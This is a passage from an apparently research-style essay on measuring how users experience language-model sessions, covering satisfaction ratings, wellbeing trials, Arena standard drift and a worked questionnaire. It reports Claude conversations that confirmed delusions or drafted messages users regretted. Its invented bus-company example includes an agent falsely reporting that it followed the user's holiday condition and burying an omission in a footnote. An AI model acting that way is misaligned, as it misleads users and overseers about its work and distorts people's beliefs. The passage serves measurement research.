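That would be the right method, since one person's ratings are not independent of each other, but it means the finding on trust comes from eight people at most. If the five tests are independent, there is also about a 23% chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05 when nothing has changed. The trust result is a reason to run a larger study, but it does not establish an effect.

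The missing follow-ups create even more uncertainty. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with two ratings, or 45%. If it fell in none of the other 111, the true share is 18% (32 of 182), and if it fell in all of them, 79% (143 of 182). Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about why the ratings are missing. A user may have ignored the window, or no email may have matched.

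Some of the decline could also come from the method. A first rating of 5 can only stay the same or fall, and asking users whether they would now rate the conversation differently may lead them to think they should. Researchers could separate these effects from real reassessment by asking for some second ratings at random times rather than after a specific event.

The interviews are stronger evidence than the averages, because one clear case is enough to show that users can change their minds and why. One participant, an estate agent, relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues. "I was saying it, like, 100%, because I was sure of the ..." she recalled. A colleague told her that the policy had been repealed, and she confirmed this elsewhere. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with a model, and raised his ratings for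 relevance and accuracy. Both changed their minds because they had checked, and a rating given in the chat window comes too early to reflect that.

### Ratings from users who acted on a model's advice

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), compares ratings of conversations in which users had acted on a model's advice with ratings of other conversations. The researchers looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might "disempower" users, meaning lead them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or to actions that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, declare someone's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

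Serious cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and the other two kinds were rarer still. To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model sorted them by whether there was a moderate or severe potential for harm, and by whether the text contained signs that the harm had occurred. The share of thumbs up compares with the average for all rated conversations as follows:

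| Kind of distortion | Potential for harm | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users perceive such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That may well be right, but Anthropic didn't ask any user twice. It compared different conversations, mostly from different people, so the study can't show that a given user was pleased with a conversation at first and regretted it later.

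The low ratings also follow partly from the definition. One of the main signs that an action had gone against a user's values was an expression of regret, such as "I regretted it instantly" or "you made me do stupid things". People who write this to a chatbot will probably not give it a thumbs up, which is how Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings. To learn how people feel after acting on advice, researchers would need to ask everyone who had sent a message written by Claude, including those who were glad they had.

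Regret can appear in the log only if the user returns to the same conversation. Someone who sends a message the model drafted, loses a friend over it and never opens the chat again will look the same in the log as a satisfied user. This is why Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a minimum.

The row on beliefs shows a limit that also applies to follow-up questions. Users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory, some of whom had ended relationships over it, still rated the conversations highly and wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Asking them again two days or two months later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then. To detect false beliefs, researchers need to check the facts independently, as they do when they measure user calibration.

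### Four weeks of logs and questionnaires

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined logs with self-reports over a longer period. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which participants received a special ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a lively voice or a reserved voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice. Participants filled in a short questionnaire about their mood after each day's use, a longer one every week, and others before and after the trial. The 981 people who finished had 31,857 conversations, or about 32 each.

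At the end of the four weeks, participants were less lonely on average than at the start but socialised less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes.

By joining the two records, the researchers could compare people's amount of use with their wellbeing. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, and their social contact declined more. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause of this correlation is uncertain because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. People who started with little social contact also used ChatGPT slightly more.

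Random assignment gives firmer evidence about voice and text, but the main comparison adjusts for time spent using the model. After this adjustment, people with either voice reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence than people who typed. The adjustment is risky because the kind of voice may have affected how long people talked. The heaviest users most often had the lively voice and a free choice of topic.

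The trial was large, but it measured only a narrow part of how people experience a session. Its daily questions covered how pleasant and how intense people's feelings were, but not whether they had reached a goal, how far they trusted the answers or how much effort the conversation had taken. The same design could easily include one question on each of those three topics.

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, suggests that wellbeing and satisfaction also need separate questions. It reanalyses a 21-day trial with 52 users of Replika, an AI companion app. The thesis sorts 36,027 turns using 16 codes for the chatbot's behaviour and 28 for the user's, then compares them with participants' reports of how much they liked the chatbot and how they were doing.

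How much people liked the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. The behaviours linked to liking it included negative self-talk, emotional distress and treating the chatbot as someone close. Declines in self-esteem and social health were linked to a largely different set of signs of distress.

A study of 52 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.38 or larger, so a weaker link between liking and wellbeing could have gone unnoticed. With 44 codes, about two would appear related to any given outcome by chance at the usual 5% level. The thesis is better evidence that satisfaction is a poor substitute for wellbeing than that the two are unrelated. Even a correlation of 0.3 would leave 91% of the variation in wellbeing unexplained.

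### Who answers, and how often

People who agree to be studied differ from those who don't. BITE's participants had to use Chrome and Gmail on their own computers, and all of them already used language models several times a week or more. In AI-Wrapped, 72% of participants were under 35 and 61% were men. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more, which leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT, disliked it and stopped. Anthropic notes that people tend to press the thumbs buttons after very good or very bad conversations.

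Of the 2,539 people who joined the OpenAI and MIT trial, 61% did not complete it. Even moderate differences in response rates can distort a result. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 sessions go well, and that users answer the questionnaire after half of the good sessions but only a fifth of the bad ones. The researchers would receive 350 good reports and 60 bad ones, and conclude that 85% of sessions went well instead of 70%. Collecting ten times as many sessions would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 85%.

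Long questionnaires are a burden on people. BITE's participants rated conversations, answered follow-ups and completed a diary every day, and were paid up to $100. Few people would do this unpaid for months. Researchers can reduce the burden by asking about a random third of sessions and limiting questions to one or two a day. The log still covers every session, so they can compare the sessions that have answers with those that don't.

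Choosing sessions at random matters because the alternatives skew the results. If the software asks only when it detects trouble, it will collect mostly complaints, and if users decide when to answer, researchers will hear about the sessions users feel like discussing.

### Changes caused by being asked

Questions can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. One BITE participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her, and she became more critical of its praise. Another said the study "made me more aware of my AI use". Their trust may have fallen partly because they were repeatedly asked about it. Over several months, users' standards may also change even if the model doesn't.

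To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign some participants to give only the second rating. If their ratings match the second ratings of participants who gave both, the first question probably had little effect. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest trying lighter forms of prompting, but their study, with eight participants, was too small for this comparison.

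People may use a model differently when they know they are being studied. Donated histories largely avoid this problem because the sessions are already over, but by then it is too late to ask users for predictions or find out how tired they were during a particular session. Researchers have to choose between undisturbed behaviour and timely answers, or use a donated history from before the study to check whether a participant's habits changed once it began. A developer who suddenly writes longer prompts in the first week of a study is probably reacting to the study.

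### Inferring satisfaction from transcripts

Researchers would not need to ask users how they felt if a language model could tell from the transcript. Models can detect some of what users report about themselves. Phang and colleagues used 25 automatic classifiers to look for emotional signs in conversations, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name, and compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support.

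Affection is easier to see in a transcript than satisfaction. Qwen3-8B's predictions of how users rated each turn were only loosely related to the actual ratings, and human readers in the search study usually missed the user's exact rating of a session. Today's best models would probably do better, but the signs themselves can be misleading. *Confiding in AI* found that distress goes with liking a companion chatbot. If so, a model that treats distress as dissatisfaction will make its worst mistakes about the people who most need attention.

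The problem of timing would remain even with a better model. The estate agent was sure of the answer when she closed her chat about the workplace policy, so a model that inferred from the transcript that she was satisfied would have been right. It might also have detected that the policy was out of date and predicted that she would be annoyed later. That warning would be useful, but it is a judgement of the answer's accuracy. Whether she found out about the mistake, and how it affected her, depended on a colleague who is not in the transcript.

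Models can still make asking cheaper. Suppose that a model predicts the user's rating for all *N* sessions in a log, and that researchers ask the users of *n* randomly chosen sessions for their real ratings. They can then use the errors in the small sample to correct the average for the whole log:

$$\text{corrected average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right)$$

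Here *ŷ* is a predicted rating and *y* a real one. If the predictions for 10,000 sessions average 4.3, and 200 users rate their sessions an average of 0.4 lower than predicted, the corrected average is 3.9. The better the predictions, the fewer people researchers need to ask for the same precision. But the correction also depends on the response rate. If most of the people asked ignore the question and the contented ones reply, the gap will look smaller than it is, and the corrected average will be too high.

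## Repeated ratings of models that did not change

Suppose a translation agency asks its staff to rate every session with a language model from 1 to 5, and the average falls from 4.2 in January to 3.7 in September. The model may have got worse, but the average would also fall if stricter people had joined the staff, if staff had begun giving the model harder texts, or if the same people now expected more from the same work. The last of these is *standard drift*, a change over time in what a rater counts as acceptable while the thing rated stays the same.

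### Models that change under the same name

Sometimes the model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked which were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The prompt told the model to work step by step, but the June version usually skipped the steps and called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76% over the same three months, so a user who complained that the model had got worse at this task could have been right about GPT-4 but not about GPT-3.5.

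*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the first test and the second.

Users can notice a fault before the company does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, and at first its staff could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

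In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, including a lower default for how long the model reasons. Another change contained a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. When a user resumed such a session, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn from then on, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Researchers scoring single replies would have missed this problem, and they could not have explained it from a log that recorded only the model's name.

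Outsiders have few ways to check whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models. All nine offer model names that refer to a particular version, but none publishes enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes sending the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and tracking the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. This revealed 37 likely changes. The method can detect a change as small as a single step of extra training, so users may not have noticed many of these.

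The agency should therefore record the date, model version and product settings for every session. Many studies of ChatGPT do not even name the version.

### 1.26 million votes on fixed models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for drift in voters' standards on Chatbot Arena. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose one, declare a tie, or vote that both are bad.

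The researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. Some were dated versions that companies sell as unchanging, such as GPT-4 of 14 March 2023. The others were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This gave 2,231 pairs, and the researchers compared each pair only with itself:

$$\text{share of "both are bad"} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

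Here α is each pair's starting level and β is the monthly change shared by all pairs. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. At 1.71 points a month, the share would rise about 21 points a year. But when the researchers estimated each month separately, the share rose 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 14 points a year. The higher figure mostly reflects 2024, which had 92% of the votes and a faster rise.

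The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose only slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models had improved considerably. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Users' harsher verdicts roughly offset this improvement.

Gostev's talk on Arena's data, *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), reports that the share has since fallen from 17–20% to about 9% among the 25 strongest models. The models in that group kept changing, so the drop does not show that standards stopped rising. Testing that would require votes on fixed pairs of models.

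### Why the ranking can stay the same

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the pattern with a simple model of a vote. A voter sees two answers of quality *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> and has a standard *r* for what is good enough. She rejects both answers when even the better one falls short:

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

A user rejects both answers if neither meets her standard, and otherwise picks the better one. If answer A is worth 60 to her and answer B is worth 50, she picks A when her standard is 55 and rejects both when it is 65. If she were asked only which answer was better, she would choose A both times.

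A higher standard can still affect the ranking indirectly, by changing which comparisons produce a winner. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 of 100 comparisons, and A wins 57 of the other 85, or 67%. Standards then rise, and voters reject both answers in ten more comparisons. A's share stays at 67% (50 of 75) if it had won seven of those ten, but falls to 63% (47 of 75) if it had won all ten.

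In the Arena data, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, give or take about 2 points over the period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes, so the evidence for a stable ranking covers only 2024.

A stable ranking makes it unlikely that voters had become careless, since careless votes would have pulled the stronger model's share towards 50%. The prompts could still have become harder, because a harder prompt that makes both answers worse by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. A delay that affects both models cancels out of a vote in the same way.

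### Rival explanations

The researchers repeated the analysis on parts of the data where other causes should matter less:

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Monthly rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Prompts alike in language, length and difficulty labels | 1.57 |
| Different prompts | Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 |
| Models served differently | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
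| Models served differently | Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise is smaller in some rows but remains in all of them. The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote was "both are bad" also rose, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

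A change in prompts remains the most serious alternative explanation, because the data contain no prompt text. A language model labelled each prompt for qualities such as complexity, but two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. Following the same voter does not solve this problem, since one person may learn to ask harder questions. Among prompts that recurred often, there was a rise of 1.61 points, but the margin of error included zero.

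The researchers also calculated how much unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter to explain the whole rise. If these differences had shifted over time as strongly as the recorded ones, prompts would have to account for about 23% of the variation in verdicts, whereas the recorded features account for 2%. Still, 23% is not absurd. It would mean that the chance of a double rejection typically varies by about 18 points from one prompt to another, and almost any two models may fail at some requests, such as one for a funny joke.

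The "same voter" means the same network address. An office or a household can share one, so a new colleague's stricter votes could look like one person growing stricter. Address sharing probably does not explain the whole result, because the rise within addresses was larger than the rise among newcomers. But the comparison of the same voter on the same pair includes only 1,292 addresses.

The cause of the higher standards is also uncertain. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that people judge a model against all the AI they have used, so that progress elsewhere makes an unchanged model seem worse. The data don't show what else voters had used. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily during those months. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next,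 so any effect of using better models must build up slowly. The votes also don't show whether people demand more or have become better at spotting faults.

Voters clearly became harsher towards these models. Rising standards are the likeliest main reason, but harder prompts may have contributed.

### Correcting for drift with fixed references

If verdicts on all fixed models drift together, researchers can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the month-by-month change in "both are bad" verdicts from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After it, three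 still did, and one appeared to be improving.

The translation agency could do something similar by running an open-weight model on its own computers and using it for a random tenth of sessions. If that model's average rating fell from 3.6 to 3.2, the corrected change for the main model would be

$$(3.7 - 4.2) - (3.2 - 3.6) = -0.1$$

Most of the half-point fall would then be common to both models. The correction can't identify the cause, because it removes the effects of harder texts and stricter staff along with those of higher standards. For the same reason, its success on Arena is not further evidence that standards rose.

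A reference must not change, which is hard to guarantee for a model that someone else runs. Saved answers to saved prompts would be safer and would also keep the task the same. The agency should also keep the uncorrected average, because if its translators now need better drafts, their lower ratings accurately reflect how well the model serves them.

### Response shift in health research

Health researchers have studied a similar problem for decades under the name *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 paper on a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before, but said in interviews that it had helped. They had apparently changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

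Response shift occurs when a change in scores is not fully explained by a change in the thing the questionnaire is meant to measure. It has three commonly cited sources, each with a likely counterpart among users of language models:

| Source | Patient | User of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| New internal standard | Rates the same back pain 3 instead of 5 after the agony of a kidney stone | Rates the same draft 3 instead of 4 after using a better model |
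| New priorities | Cares more about friendships after losing mobility | Cares more about sources after an embarrassing error |
| New meaning | Counts exhaustion as part of mental health after a depression | Counts checking time as part of "effort" |

Standard drift corresponds to the first row. All three rows can affect answers to a questionnaire about whole sessions, because words like "helpful" leave users to decide what matters.

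One common method is the *then-test*, in which patients rate their original condition again at the end of a study. If a patient first rated her fatigue 6 and now says it was a 4 at the time, her standard may have changed. But she may also misremember, or assume she was less tired before her treatment. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods and found that the results of each have such alternative explanations and that no method is best overall. The second ratings in the BITE study have the same weakness, because a user who lowers her rating of an old conversation may have discovered an error in it or raised her standard.

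The closest equivalent to a fixed reference model is a *vignette*, a short description of an imaginary patient that real patients rate more than once. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020), 93 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rated the same 16 vignettes twice, three to six months apart. Individual ratings changed a lot but in no consistent direction, and only three of the 16 averages changed significantly. One person's ratings of a fixed item are therefore too unstable to correct their other answers. Averages over many people are steadier, which helps explain why the correction worked with Arena's large samples.

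Response shifts are common but usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 87% found at least one response shift, but only 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested showed one. Changes in respondents' internal standards typically had a Cohen's *d* of 0.20 to 0.30. The largest difference between two versions of Claude in the journaling study was only slightly larger, so a shift of this size could hide a real improvement.

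### From votes to session questionnaires

Users answer a question such as "How much of what you came for did you get?" by comparing the session with a standard of their own, as Arena voters do when they vote "both are bad". The answers will probably drift somewhat too, but no one has measured this. About 86% of the Arena votes followed a single turn, and the voters had chosen to test models on a public website. Someone who has worked with a model for three hours may judge it by whether the work got done, and that standard could be more stable.

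Measures in the four domains may also drift differently. User calibration should be the least affected, since researchers compare a stated probability with what happened. Ratings of strain could rise or fall, because a user may lose patience with corrections or get better at making them. Goal attainment scores will almost certainly drift, because the user sets the expected outcome herself and may set it higher each month. But she writes it down, so researchers can see how far her expectations have moved.

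Fixed references are harder to arrange for sessions than for single answers. A user who repeats a task with the same model already knows how it went last time. If she rates a saved conversation instead, she becomes a third-party rater, and she may apply a different standard to other people's sessions than to her own. Giving the old model to new participants each month avoids both problems, but then each month's ratings come from different people.

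An experiment could test the main idea directly. Participants would all rate sessions with one fixed model, then a randomly chosen half would use a stronger model for a month, and then everyone would rate the fixed model again on similar new tasks. If those who had used the stronger model now rated the fixed model lower than the others did, the difference would come from what they had become used to.

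## A worked questionnaire and log for one long session

None of the instruments described so far covers all four domains in a single session. The illustrative one below does, but nobody has validated it, and the session is invented.

An analyst at a bus company spends a Tuesday afternoon with an agent that can read her files and run code. Fares rose in March, and she wants to know which five routes have lost the most passengers since then, compared with the same months last year. She needs a ranked list and a chart for a meeting on Thursday morning.

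### When to ask

1. Before the session, she writes down her goal, what would count as reaching it, and any conditions the agent must respect. Her condition is to leave out school holidays in both years. She also estimates her chance of reaching the goal that afternoon (80%) and notes what she has heard about the model.
2. During the session, software keeps the log. It picks up to three of the agent's reports of finished work at random and asks her how likely each one is to be true. She presses a button if her goal changes.
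3. At the end, she answers 15 questions.
4. Two days later, she answers four more: how much of her final goal she reached, what she did with the result, whether anyone found an error in it, and how long any repairs took.

Participants took an average of 4.2 minutes to fill in the ten items of Müller and colleagues' hallucination scale, so 15 items should take about six minutes. The whole procedure might take the analyst 12 minutes of a four-hour afternoon. Researchers can use longer questionnaires in a laboratory. In *CoWriter* (2026), participants rated 37 statements after each of two writing sessions and also answered questions on workload and usability. At that rate, someone who reported on ten sessions would have to rate 370 statements.

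Before a session, researchers often ask about people's prior experience but not their expectations. *Treadstone* (2026), which tested a multi-agent platform for analysing data, began with questions about participants' experience with data tools and chatbots and their knowledge of the subject. Participants then filled in the System Usability Scale after each condition. From these answers, researchers can't tell whether a low score came from a bad session or from high expectations.

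Expectations can affect ratings even after people have used a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models and a description of it that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before using the model, people with the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people with the modest one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work depended on the model, not the description.

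People's impressions of the model changed according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change. The method may partly explain this difference, because each person rated their own impressions, expectations and confidence, while GPT-5 scored the work. Someone in a good mood could have rated all three highly. The lasting effect of the description is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

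### The fifteen items

| No. | Question | Answer | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| | **Goals** | | |
| 1 | How much of the goal you wrote down at the start did you reach? | 1 (none) to 5 (all) | The written goal and the saved result |
| 2 | How much of the goal you had at the end did you reach? | 1 (none) to 5 (all) | Goal changes and the saved result |
| 3 | How much of the result can you use as it stands? | 1 (none) to 5 (all) | What the user did with the result |
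| 4 | How well did the agent keep to your conditions? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | The written conditions and the agent's commands |
| | **User calibration** | | |
| 5 | How likely is it that the main result is correct? | 0–100% | A second analyst's recalculation |
| 6 | How likely is it that every figure in the result comes from your data? | 0–100% | The saved files |
| 7 | How likely is it that the result will need no corrections in the next two days? | 0–100% | The follow-up |
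| | **Refusals** | | |
| 8 | How many times did the agent decline all or part of a request? | A number | A coder's count of full and partial refusals |
| 9 | How clear was it what the agent had declined, and why? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), or "there was none" | The wording of the refusals |
| 10 | How much did refusals hold up your work? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal), or "there was none" | Time until the user got what she needed or gave up |
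| 11 | Was there anything you decided not to ask because you expected a refusal? | Yes or no, and what | Nothing in the log |
| | **Strain** | | |
| 12 | How much mental effort did the session take? | 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal) | Active time |
| 13 | How rushed did you feel? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) | Planned and actual finishing times |
| 14 | How frustrated did you feel? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) | Corrections and restarts |
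| 15 | How tiring was it to check the agent's work? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) | Checking time |

The checks are strongest for the calibration items, which have right answers, and weakest for the strain items. Items 12 to 14 follow the NASA-TLX but omit its performance scale, which would overlap with the items on goals.

The questionnaire has no pairs of opposite statements like those in Müller and colleagues' scale. Such pairs would make it much longer, and reverse-scored items caused trouble in Chen and colleagues' scale of emotional bonds with AI.

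### The log for one afternoon

| Field | Source | Entry for this session |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Software | Full name of the version, including its date |
| Settings | Software | Medium reasoning; could run code but not search the web |
| Memory state | Software | No notes from earlier sessions; older messages condensed into a summary at 15:32 |
| Time | Software | 13:00 to 17:00, with 2 hours 45 minutes of active work |
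| Turns | Software | 34 |
| Reports of finished work | Software | 9, of which the software asked about 3 |
| Refusals | Software and coder | 14:20: declined to track individual travel cards, citing privacy, but agreed once she explained that the card numbers were scrambled. 14:45: left four routes out of a table for lack of data and mentioned this only in a footnote |
| Corrections | Coder | 6, of which 4 came after 15:32 |
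| Goal changes | User | 15:10: compare groups of routes along the same roads, because the company had merged several routes in April |
| Checking time | Software and user | 35 minutes |
| Independent check | Second analyst | Two of the five groups on the list are wrong |
| Use of the result | User, two days later | Corrected on Wednesday in 50 minutes, then used at the meeting |

The log should give the exact model version, as Morabito and colleagues' study does in listing "claude-3-5-haiku-20241022" for the model that participants saw as "Claude 3.5". Settings and memory need their own fields because of faults like the Claude Code bug that affected only resumed sessions.

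The memory field may also explain what went wrong here. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software around it can replace the older messages with a summary. If the summary left out that the holiday rule applied to both years, the agent would have lost part of her instruction. At 15:50, the agent reported that it had left out the school holidays, but it had done so only for this year. Last year's averages for school routes still included quiet holiday weeks, which hid part of those routes' drop in passengers. On Wednesday, a colleague noticed that the list had no school routes.

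Users' expectations affect how they work, so the log doesn't measure the model's quality alone. On Morabito and colleagues' most open-ended task, inventing funny phrases from sets of initials, people given the flattering description sent more and shorter messages than the others. Many corrections may therefore mean that the user expected too much.

### Scoring the four domains

The analyst answered 2, 5, 4 and 5 to the questions on goals. The 2, her answer to item 1, is for her original plan to rank single routes, which she gave up for a good reason. Including it in the average would penalise her for learning something, so her goals score is the average of items 2 to 4, or 4.7 out of 5. Item 1 appears beside that score, with her reason for changing the plan. Two days later, she lowered her answer to item 2 from 5 to 3.

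She also gave the agent full marks for keeping to her conditions, although the logged commands show that it broke the only one she set. Without the log, researchers would have counted her rating as evidence that the agent followed instructions.

Her calibration score combines the three questions during the session with items 5 to 7:

| Prediction | Her confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent removed the duplicate records | 90% | True |
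| It left out school holidays | 80% | False |
| The chart matches the table | 90% | True |
| The main result is correct | 90% | False |
| Every figure comes from her data | 80% | True |
| The result will need no corrections | 80% | False |

Her average confidence was 85% and half of her predictions came true, so she was overconfident by 35 percentage points. Her Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time. But all three failures came from the same mistake about the holidays, so the six predictions contain less information than six unrelated ones would.

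The refusal items measure different things, so they aren't averaged. The analyst counted one refusal and the coder found two, because the analyst had missed the footnote about the four routes. She found it fairly clear what the agent had declined (4) and felt the refusal held her up only a little (2). She also wrote that she had wanted to compare drivers' sickness records with the lost passengers but didn't ask.

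On the strain questions, she answered 4 for mental effort, 2 for feeling rushed, 2 for frustration and 4 for how tiring the checks were, an average of 3.0.

Suppose her manager wants a single number. One way to get it is to put each domain on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and take the average. For calibration, the score is 100 minus the size of the gap, and for refusals it is the average of items 9 and 10, with item 10 reversed. A colleague who used the same agent for a different task gets the same total:

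| Domain | Analyst | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 92 | 42 |
| User calibration | 65 | 95 |
| Refusals | 75 | 75 |
| Strain (100 = none) | 50 | 69 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

The analyst left with a wrong list that she believed was correct. The colleague got less than half of what he wanted, but he knew it and could look for help elsewhere. To improve the analyst's session, developers would have to make the agent report its own work more accurately, while the colleague needs an agent that can do his task. The average also weights the four domains equally, which is an arbitrary choice.

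Totals hide similar differences in real data. The overall average on Müller and colleagues' scale, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.24. In 23% of evaluations, participants agreed that the chatbot frequently gave false information, but in 44% they agreed that it presented false information confidently and misleadingly.

### Scoring the same transcript reply by reply

Single-output scoring should accompany this questionnaire, using the same transcripts. A rater grades each of the agent's 34 replies without seeing the analyst's answers. The grades can help locate problems in the session, and raters can also grade sessions whose users never filled in the questionnaire.

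The rater needs to see the agent's commands and files as well as its replies. The reply at 15:50 was clear and polite and stated that the holidays were gone, so a rater who saw only the text would probably have given it full marks.

Automatic ratings should not replace users' answers, even though software can grade far more replies than people can. *Substance over Style* (2025), a study of conversational coaching agents, had users, experts and an automatic rater answer the same four questionnaires. On the first, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.52 between users and experts and 0.21 between users and the automatic rater. Users also agreed more with the experts on two of the other three questionnaires, and about equally with both (around 0.25) on the remaining one.

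Disagreement between the two kinds of score can be useful. Müller and colleagues suggest that if a model does well on accuracy tests but users find its errors hard to recognise, designers should work on how it displays sources and uncertainty. They present this as a hypothesis and propose dropping the combined method if users' ratings add nothing to the accuracy scores.

### Testing the questionnaire

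Boateng and colleagues recommend starting with at least twice as many items as the final version will need, which here means 30 or more. Five to seven experts who did not write the items then judge whether each item fits its domain.

The next step is *cognitive interviews*, in which people answer the draft questions and describe how they arrive at each answer. Boateng and colleagues advise 5 to 15 interviews, in two or three rounds, so that researchers can test their revisions. They cite a questionnaire on drug injection whose developers dropped eight items after interviewing seven people. For the analyst's questionnaire, the interviews should cover item 8 in particular, because some users may count "I couldn't open the file" as declining a request, while others may count only refusals on principle.

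Researchers then run a factor analysis, in which items 2 to 4 should form one factor and items 12 to 15 another. They leave out the calibration items because they can't score them without the outcomes. They also leave out the refusal items, because these record separate facts and many users will have had no refusals to rate.

A factor structure that fits one group of people may fit it only by chance. Researchers therefore test the structure on a new sample with a *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which they state in advance which items belong together and measure how well that grouping reproduces the correlations in the new data. Chen and colleagues randomly split 474 users who had an emotional bond with an AI into two equal groups. They used the first group to cut the questionnaire from 49 items to 20 and the second to confirm its four factors. Both groups came from the same survey of mostly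 young, educated people in China, so a separately recruited sample would have been a harder test.

To measure test-retest reliability, researchers could ask the analyst to answer items 2 to 4 and 12 to 15 again on Wednesday morning, before she shows the list to anyone. They would compare the two sets of answers only for users who had learned nothing new about their results. Some users will remember what they ticked, which makes the questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

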